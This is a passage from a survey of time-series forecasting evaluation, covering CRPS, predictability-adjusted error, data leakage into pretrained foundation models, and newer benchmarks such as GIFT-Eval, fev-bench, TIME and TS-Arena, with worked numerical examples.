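In the example of the cold spells, no single number describes the situation well. A probabilistic forecast can state it exactly, as an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of 5. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how close such a forecast comes to the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

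Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, y is the value that occurred, and the second term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so researchers can use it to compare probabilistic and single-number forecasts on one scale.

For the 80/20 forecast, F is 0.8 between 0 and 5. The score is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 if the outcome is 0, and 5 × 0.8² = 3.2 if it is 5. The average over the ten days is 0.8, which is better than model A's 1.0 and model B's 1.6. The CRPS also penalises ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

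Saqur and colleagues recommend the CRPS, as do Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto. Using it would change the task, because most models in the standard tables output one number per step rather than a distribution. Papers also usually compute the CRPS separately for each step and take the mean, which, like MSE, can hide how error grows along the horizon and differs between channels.

### Adjusting for difficulty

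A low MSE may mean a good model or an easy dataset. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by estimating how predictable each test window is. They treat the past and future parts of a window as sums of waves of different frequencies. At each frequency f, they estimate the squared coherence γ²(f), the share of the future's variation that a linear model could explain from the past. They do this by cutting each part into overlapping segments and averaging over them.

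The variation left unexplained, plus the squared gap between the means of the two parts, gives a reference error. Comparing this with the variance of the future part gives the predictability P:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{ref}} = (\bar{y}-\bar{x})^2 + \sum_f S(f)\left(1-\gamma^2(f)\right) \qquad P = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{ref}}}{\text{Var}(y)}\right)$$

In these formulas, x is the past part of the window, y is the future part, and S(f) is the amount of variation in y at frequency f. A window with P near 1 should be easy to forecast, and one with P near 0 should be hard.

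Feng and colleagues tested five models with L equal to H and kept the incomplete last batch. The reference error correlated with the model's actual error at 0.8 or higher in 123 of 150 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. The lowest correlation was 0.44, for DLinear on ETTh2 at H = 720. On Electricity, the reference error correlated with DLinear's errors at 0.86 or higher, while three older entropy-based measures of predictability never correlated with them above 0.26.

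Part of this agreement arises because the reference error, which is calculated from the actual future values, grows with their variance, as does the MSE of almost any model. If the swings in a window double in size, both errors roughly quadruple. Entropy-based measures largely ignore the size of the swings, which gives the reference error an advantage in the comparison. A stricter test would check whether the reference error predicts a model's MSE better than the variance of the future window alone.

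Feng and colleagues call the reference a lower bound for a certain class of linear predictors, but trained models often do better. In 13 of the 30 combinations of dataset and horizon, the reference error is higher than the average MSE of the five models. On Traffic at H = 96, the reference error is 0.803, while iTransformer's is 0.394. The models can beat the reference because they learn from thousands of training windows, while the reference uses only the current window. The reference is therefore a rough guide to difficulty, but it does not limit how accurate a model can be.

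The method does reveal differences that are not visible in MSE. At H = 96, the average MSE of the five models is almost the same on Weather (0.177) and Electricity (0.166). Dividing these errors by the variance of the future values gives 2.81 for Weather and 0.42 for Electricity, so Weather is much harder relative to how much its values vary. On ETTh1 at H = 96, all five models have an MSE between 0.381 and 0.391, but grouping the windows of one channel by predictability shows that TimesNet is better on the hard windows and DLinear is better on the easy ones.

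Predictability also changes over time within a single channel, so a model's score depends on which months are in the test set. Users cannot use the groups to choose a model in advance, because computing P requires the future values. Grouping windows this way also selects them by their outcomes, which risks the same bias as the retailer's check on bestsellers.

### Structure and decisions

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want researchers to judge forecasts on three criteria. Statistical fidelity is closeness to the actual values, measured with scores such as MASE and CRPS. Structural coherence is whether a forecast preserves the series' trend and seasonal pattern and handles regime changes. Decision-level relevance is whether it helps with decisions such as planning capacity or managing risk. They don't define a formula for the last two or test whether using these criteria would change rankings.

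A small example shows what structural coherence could add. Suppose a load will be 5 in one of two hours and 0 in the other, with either order equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected MSE is 2.5 for both hours, with an MSE of 6.25. A forecast of 5 and then 0 is perfect half the time and wrong in both hours otherwise, so its expected MSE is 12.5. But it always gets the height of the peak right, while the 2.5 forecast puts the peak at half its true height. The 5 and 0 forecast would therefore be more useful to an operator who needs to know the maximum load, even though its expected MSE is twice as high.

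Defenders of pointwise errors can reply that the operator asked the wrong question, because a model can forecast the maximum load directly and be scored on that forecast. The statistical literature supports this reply. An error measure is consistent for a quantity if reporting that quantity truthfully gives the best expected score. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains that strictly consistent measures reward truthful forecasts. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), scoring forecasts with a measure that is not consistent for the requested quantity can lead to grossly misguided conclusions. MSE is consistent for the mean and MAE for the median, but a general measure of how realistic a forecast looks is usually not consistent for any quantity a user has requested.

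The cost of acting on a forecast can often be written as an average of pointwise errors too. In the cold-spell example, suppose a unit of shortage costs 9 and a unit of surplus costs 1. Forecasting 0 then costs an average of 9 per day, forecasting 1 costs 8, and forecasting 5 costs 4. Forecasting 5 costs the least, even though it has the worst MSE and MAE of the three. Because this average weights shortages more heavily than surpluses, the best forecast is the 90% quantile rather than the mean or the median.

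Developers can also easily choose measures of structure that favour their model. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest that when a model splits a series into trend and seasonal parts, evaluation should check whether the forecast preserves those parts, which is a test such a model is built to pass. Tests of structure can also penalise a good forecast. For a random walk, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a flat line, which would fail most tests of structural realism because it has no trend, no cycle and none of the volatility of the real series. Naming the measure before running the models, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* recommends for error measures, would prevent developers from choosing one afterwards, but someone would still have to decide which features of the series matter to its users.

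## Pretrained models, leaked test data and replacement benchmarks (2024 to 2026)

Each model in the re-runs learned only from the training part of the dataset it was tested on. A pretrained forecasting model, or time-series foundation model, instead learns from a large collection of series from many fields. It can then forecast a new series from that series' recent past without any training on it, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, all from 2024, are early examples.

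A chronological split can't keep test data out of a model's pretraining. On ETTh1, the split keeps readings from late October 2017 onwards out of training, but it applies only to that file. A team assembling a pretraining collection in 2024 may include all of ETTh1, or another record of electricity demand from the same winter.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call the first case direct leakage and the second indirect leakage. Indirect leakage can occur without any shared data if the training and test series move together. A model trained on German share prices through the spring of 2020 has learned the shape of the pandemic crash and can reproduce it when forecasting American shares for the same weeks, although no forecaster had that information at the time.

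Of 401 datasets traced through 22 published models, only 6%, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The rest include ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, which Lag-Llama's developers used for pretraining and other teams treat as zero-shot tests.

Searching for a dataset's name misses some overlaps between training and test data. The Electricity dataset is also called ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. Chronos's training collection includes solar power data from every US state, at 5-minute and hourly intervals, while one popular benchmark tests only on the Alabama plants, at intervals from ten minutes to a week.

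### How much leakage helps

The measured effects range from a 43% reduction in error to no detectable change. In the experiment with the largest effect, which Meyer and colleagues describe, Rodrigo and Ortiz withheld the Madrid metro's 2024 passenger numbers and trained a model on bus, road and train traffic. The mean absolute error was 439 when those series stopped before the metro's test period and 248 when they continued through it. Few real training collections would help as much, because nearly every series in this one was correlated with metro traffic.

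Meyer and colleagues then trained a small Transformer on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and forecast the American S&P 500 index through 2020. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020, overlapping the forecast period. Over ten seeds, the average error up to 1 May was 217 without the overlap and 190 with it, and afterwards the two were level. The 12% reduction is about three standard errors, so training noise is an unlikely explanation. But the test covers one index and one crash, and the version with the overlap also had its settings tuned on stock data from late 2020.

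The main evidence on direct leakage is an experiment on Moirai in *GIFT-Eval* by Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024). The original model's training data contained 0.1% of their new test data, and they retrained it on data that contained none. Meyer and colleagues calculated that the original model's percentage error was lower than the retrained model's by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The gap was 4 points for the small version of Moirai and 34 for the large one.

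These averages probably overstate the effect. The table behind them lists the same six pairs of scores under two dataset names. Three of the large model's twelve comparisons, two of them duplicates, account for almost two thirds of its gap. In all three, the clean large model did much worse than the clean small one, which looks more like a retraining failure than a benefit of leakage. Without those three, the large model's gap falls to 16 points. The two training collections also differed in more than the leaked data.

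Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect with a better-controlled design. Chronos's public training files contain daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from others in the same network. They matched 299 windows to the training files value by value and compared them with 300 windows from nearby gauges for the same years, 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast. They scored four sizes of Chronos by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred.

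All four did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. Rainfall at those gauges was harder to forecast, and after adjusting for this, the data rule out an advantage of more than about 5% to 6%. For one version, that limit corresponds to assigning about 10% more probability to the observed values, as a geometric average over the whole horizon. The study could reliably detect only a true effect of 11.5% or more. It measures what a gauge's own record adds when the training data already include the same storms from neighbouring gauges, so it provides little evidence about indirect leakage.

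In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues planted windows in a training set and counted how many times a model had to train on one before forecasting it noticeably better. Chronos needed 8 to 40 exposures, depending on its size and the test, TimesFM needed about 10, and Lag-Llama needed 80 to 320. The small Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos originally trained on each day of a gauge's record about once, and on an exact 576-day window almost never, which would explain the small gap. TimesFM also improved on windows when it had trained only on near-copies or blends of them, so indirect leakage may matter more for that model.

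None of these numbers can be used to correct scores on ETTh1. A training collection may contain that file several times, at different intervals and under different names, and the file's daily cycle is much easier to learn than rainfall.

### Zero-shot forecasts beside models trained at L = 96

Even without leakage, a zero-shot score is not directly comparable to a score for iTransformer at L = 96, because the two models can receive very different amounts of history. At the first test origin of ETTh1, iTransformer receives four days of readings. By then the file holds 11,520 hours, or 16 months, and a pretrained model can use as many of them as its input limit allows. The original Chronos reads 512 steps, about three weeks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a model for data tables that can also forecast, lists a limit of 32,768 steps, more than the entire ETTh1 file. A long input includes weekly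 cycles and the validation months, which the Informer code never uses to fit a model's parameters.

The trained model has an advantage too, because it was trained on 8,640 hours of data from the same transformer it is tested on. If the zero-shot model wins, the reason could be its pretraining or its longer input window. Running it at L = 96 as well as at full length would help separate the two effects. L should also be tuned for the trained model, for the reasons raised in the dispute over linear models.

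The form of a model's forecast also affects its score. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, tested twelve pretrained models, nine of which output quantiles. The natural single-number forecast from a quantile model is the median, which suits MAE better than MSE. Some pretrained models also use other channels when forecasting a series. *TS-ICL* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, notes that Chronos-2, Toto, Moirai and VisionTS do so in Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, while the rest use one series at a time.

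### What the replacement benchmarks change

Several groups have built new benchmarks, mostly for pretrained models. The table compares four of them with the classic procedure: GIFT-Eval (Aksu and colleagues), TIME (Qiao and colleagues), fev-bench (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) and TS-Arena (2025), a live platform.

| | Classic procedure | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME | TS-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
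| Data | up to 9 public datasets | 23 datasets, 97 combinations | 96 datasets, 100 tasks | 50 little-used datasets, 98 tasks | 186 live energy series |
| Test part | usually the last 20%, windows one step apart | last 10%, windows do not overlap | up to 20 forecast origins | length set for each dataset, windows do not overlap | the next one or three days |
| Look-back window | often 96 | no common L | all earlier history available | no common L | latest 1,000 steps |
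| Horizons in steps | 96 to 720 | 6 to 900 | one realistic length per task | one to three, set by use | 72 or 96 |
| Error measures | standardised MSE and MAE | percentage error and CRPS | MASE and scaled quantile loss | MASE and CRPS | MASE |
| Naive baseline | rarely | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary | mean over horizons, or count of wins | relative error and average rank | relative error and win rate | relative error | Elo rating |

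Two other benchmarks make smaller changes. According to Shchur and colleagues, ProbTS has 18 datasets and adds quantile forecasts to the usual point forecasts. TSFM-Bench has 21 datasets and tests models after no training on a dataset, after training on a small part of its training data, and after training on all of it. *TS-Arena* criticizes TSFM-Bench for relying on well-known datasets that developers also use for pretraining.

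GIFT-Eval is the closest to the long-horizon task. For most datasets, it has a short horizon and, where the data allow, two longer ones of 10 and 15 times that length, such as 48, 480 and 720 steps. In the original 2024 results, PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, had the best average rank at long horizons, 4.43 against 5.43 for the best pretrained model. Pretrained models led at short horizons. Aksu and colleagues attribute the weak long forecasts of TimesFM and Chronos to step-by-step forecasting. A year later, Shchur and colleagues found that every pretrained model in their main table did better than the best trained and statistical models, but they used shorter horizons, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand.

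fev-bench also adds covariates, which are other facts that may help a forecast, such as prices or planned promotions. On the 42 tasks where these change over time, they raised Chronos-2's reduction in error, relative to a seasonal naive forecast, from 40.9% to 47.0%. Letting the same model combine channels on 35 multivariate tasks raised it only from 54.4% to 55.0%. The long argument over channel mixing may therefore have concerned the smaller of two possible gains.

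For TIME, Qiao and colleagues chose datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and set horizons with the help of experts and a language model. For a water-quality dataset from Darwin with a reading every 15 minutes, the horizons are four hours, one day and three days. Its test windows cover 90 days, so even the longest horizon has 30 separate windows per series, compared with four for ETTh1 at H = 720. TIME's screening flags channels that look like pure noise for removal and replaces extreme outliers with the previous valid reading. This removes sensor faults, but it also makes the benchmark cleaner than the data a user will have and less like the irregular series that Saqur and colleagues wanted.

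### Averaging relative errors

To put datasets on one scale, these benchmarks divide each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the same task. TIME and fev-bench then take the geometric mean of the ratios. For model A on R tasks,

$$G_A = \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{A,r}}{E_{N,r}}\right)^{1/R}$$

where E is an error such as MASE and N stands for the naive forecast. A value below 1 means that the model beats the naive forecast on average. fev-bench reports 1 − G as a skill score.

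Suppose there are two tasks, on which the naive forecast has errors of 1.0 and 2.0:

| Model | Error, task 1 | Error, task 2 | Ratios | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 and 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The arithmetic mean ranks B first, while the geometric mean ranks A first. The argument for the geometric mean is that its ranking does not depend on the baseline. If B replaces the naive forecast as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.625 and 1.5, and their arithmetic mean of 1.06 ranks A below B. If A is the baseline, B's arithmetic mean is 1.13, which ranks B below A. The ratio of A's geometric mean to B's is 0.97 with any baseline, because the baseline's errors cancel.

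But A loses to the naive forecast on half the tasks, which its good average hides. A very small ratio also has a large effect. A ratio of 0.01 on one task out of 100 lowers the geometric mean by about 4.5%, and fev-bench clips ratios more extreme than that.

The result also depends on what counts as one task. Qiao and colleagues found that rankings changed when they averaged over individual channels instead of whole datasets, and they consider the right level of averaging an open question. In GIFT-Eval, 42 of the 97 combinations repeat a dataset at a longer horizon, so those datasets count two or three times.

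Shchur and colleagues also estimate how much a lead depends on the choice of tasks. They resample their 100 tasks 1,000 times, drawing 100 each time with repeats allowed, and recalculate the comparison for each sample. In their 2025 results, Chronos-2's lead held up, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to each other to rank. Few papers on the classic datasets include such a check. By September 2026, the benchmark's ranking included newer models. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its own model placed sixth among 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

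### Forecasts made before the data exist

Meyer and colleagues argue that the only way to rule out both forms of leakage is to test on data recorded after the training data of every model in the comparison. TS-Arena, a platform from the same university group, applies this rule. At a set time each day, it releases the latest 1,000 readings of a series. Participants must upload a forecast before the next reading arrives, which leaves them about 14 minutes for data recorded every 15 minutes. Once the full horizon has passed, the platform computes the errors and updates each model's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises when a model beats others.

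However, the team produced the published TS-Arena ratings for 2025 by running the models on that year's data afterwards, not from live forecasts. Each model was entered only from its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest rating, while TiRex had a lower average MASE than Chronos-2 (0.682 against 0.732). The two averages are not comparable, because Chronos-2's covers only the period from October.

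*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a November study of carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, separates the two kinds of test. Its main test uses only hours after the models' release, which keeps the outcomes out of pretraining. The team made these forecasts after the outcomes had occurred, however, and such a test alone cannot stop researchers from choosing settings that suit the outcomes, though this team registered its plan in advance. A separate log holds 96-hour forecasts that a scheduled program issues while most of those hours are still in the future.

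Two more live benchmarks appeared in 2026. *Impermanent* uses activity on the software site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS* uses public data streams from several fields and scores each model only on tasks issued after it joined.

Comparing a model's score on new data with its old benchmark score is not a reliable way to estimate leakage, because the two datasets may differ in difficulty. In the rainfall study, windows from 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than those from 2010 to 2014, by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges. Comparing models with each other on the same new windows avoids this problem.

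### Objections to the new benchmarks

Live tests are slow, especially at long horizons. With hourly data and H = 720, each forecast takes 30 days to score, and a year yields only 12 non-overlapping forecasts. With daily data, the first score would take almost two years. TS-Arena's longest horizon is 96 steps, the shortest in the classic set, so it cannot yet replace the long-horizon benchmark. It also covers only energy. Shchur and colleagues regard live tests as a complement to fixed ones, because developers need quick results to improve a model.

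Test data from a fixed benchmark can still leak into training. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing prevents future developers from training on TIME's public data, although *TS-ICL* describes the benchmark as completely free of leakage. New datasets can also leak indirectly if a model has trained on related series from the same months as the test data.

fev-bench relies on developers to report which test datasets they trained on. It then replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. In the 2025 results, this applied to 10 of 100 tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 for Moirai-2.0, so more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's result belonged to another model. Dropping the tasks would have meant either testing models on different sets or shrinking the benchmark with every new entry. Shchur and colleagues checked the effect by removing Moirai-2.0 and all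 ten tasks that any other model had trained on, and the ranking of the rest stayed the same.

Their rule counts training as leakage only if it used the same dataset at the same interval. A model trained on the 15-minute readings of ETTm1 would therefore pass as zero-shot on ETTh1, the hourly record of the same electrical transformer. Meyer and colleagues would count this as indirect leakage, which is the safer rule because the two files follow the same daily movements.

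Models that need training take up most of the computing time. On fev-bench, the median running time for 100 series was 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and 829 seconds for TFT, a network trained anew for each task. The Chronos-2 figure excludes pretraining, but a small group with a new trainable design must still run 100 separate training jobs. A 20-task version of fev-bench reduces this work.

Many developers of these benchmarks also build models. Amazon researchers developed both fev-bench and Chronos, and Salesforce researchers developed both GIFT-Eval and Moirai. Two of the researchers behind TIME work at Datadog, which makes Toto. TIME's first results give no sign of favouritism, since Toto ranked below Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex. In May 2026, *Toto 2.0* (2026) reported that new versions of the model took the top three places on TIME. Live scoring would make such results easier to trust,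 because developers could not study the test data beforehand.

### Settings in 2026 papers

Researchers who train a separate model for each dataset have mostly stayed with the old collection, but they disagree on the input length L. Yu and colleagues kept L = 96 on nine classic datasets. *PESD-TSF* (Wang, Jiao and Zhang, 2026) describes L = 720, which is 7.5 times as much history, as the standard protocol. The MSAR paper reports results with a tuned L. Copying scores from all three into one table would repeat the unequal comparison of 2022.

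Older reporting habits also persist. The main tables in Wang and colleagues' paper give only averages for each dataset and include no naive baseline. According to the text, the new model ranks first in 35 of 38 comparisons, so it should lose at most three. The table of classic datasets alone shows four losses, two of them on ETTh2, where PatchTST has an MSE of 0.324 and the new model 0.339.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published both this paper and TIME in 2026. TIME criticises applying horizons such as 720 steps to every dataset. The conference evidently does not hold forecasting papers to one standard of evaluation. The stricter rules come from individual benchmarks such as fev-bench, which requires training data to be reported.

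The newest models trained on individual datasets and the newest pretrained models are seldom tested on the same benchmark. TIME's main comparison includes twelve pretrained models and a seasonal naive forecast, but no network trained on the individual datasets. PatchTST is one of the few models with scores in the classic tables as well as in GIFT-Eval and fev-bench.
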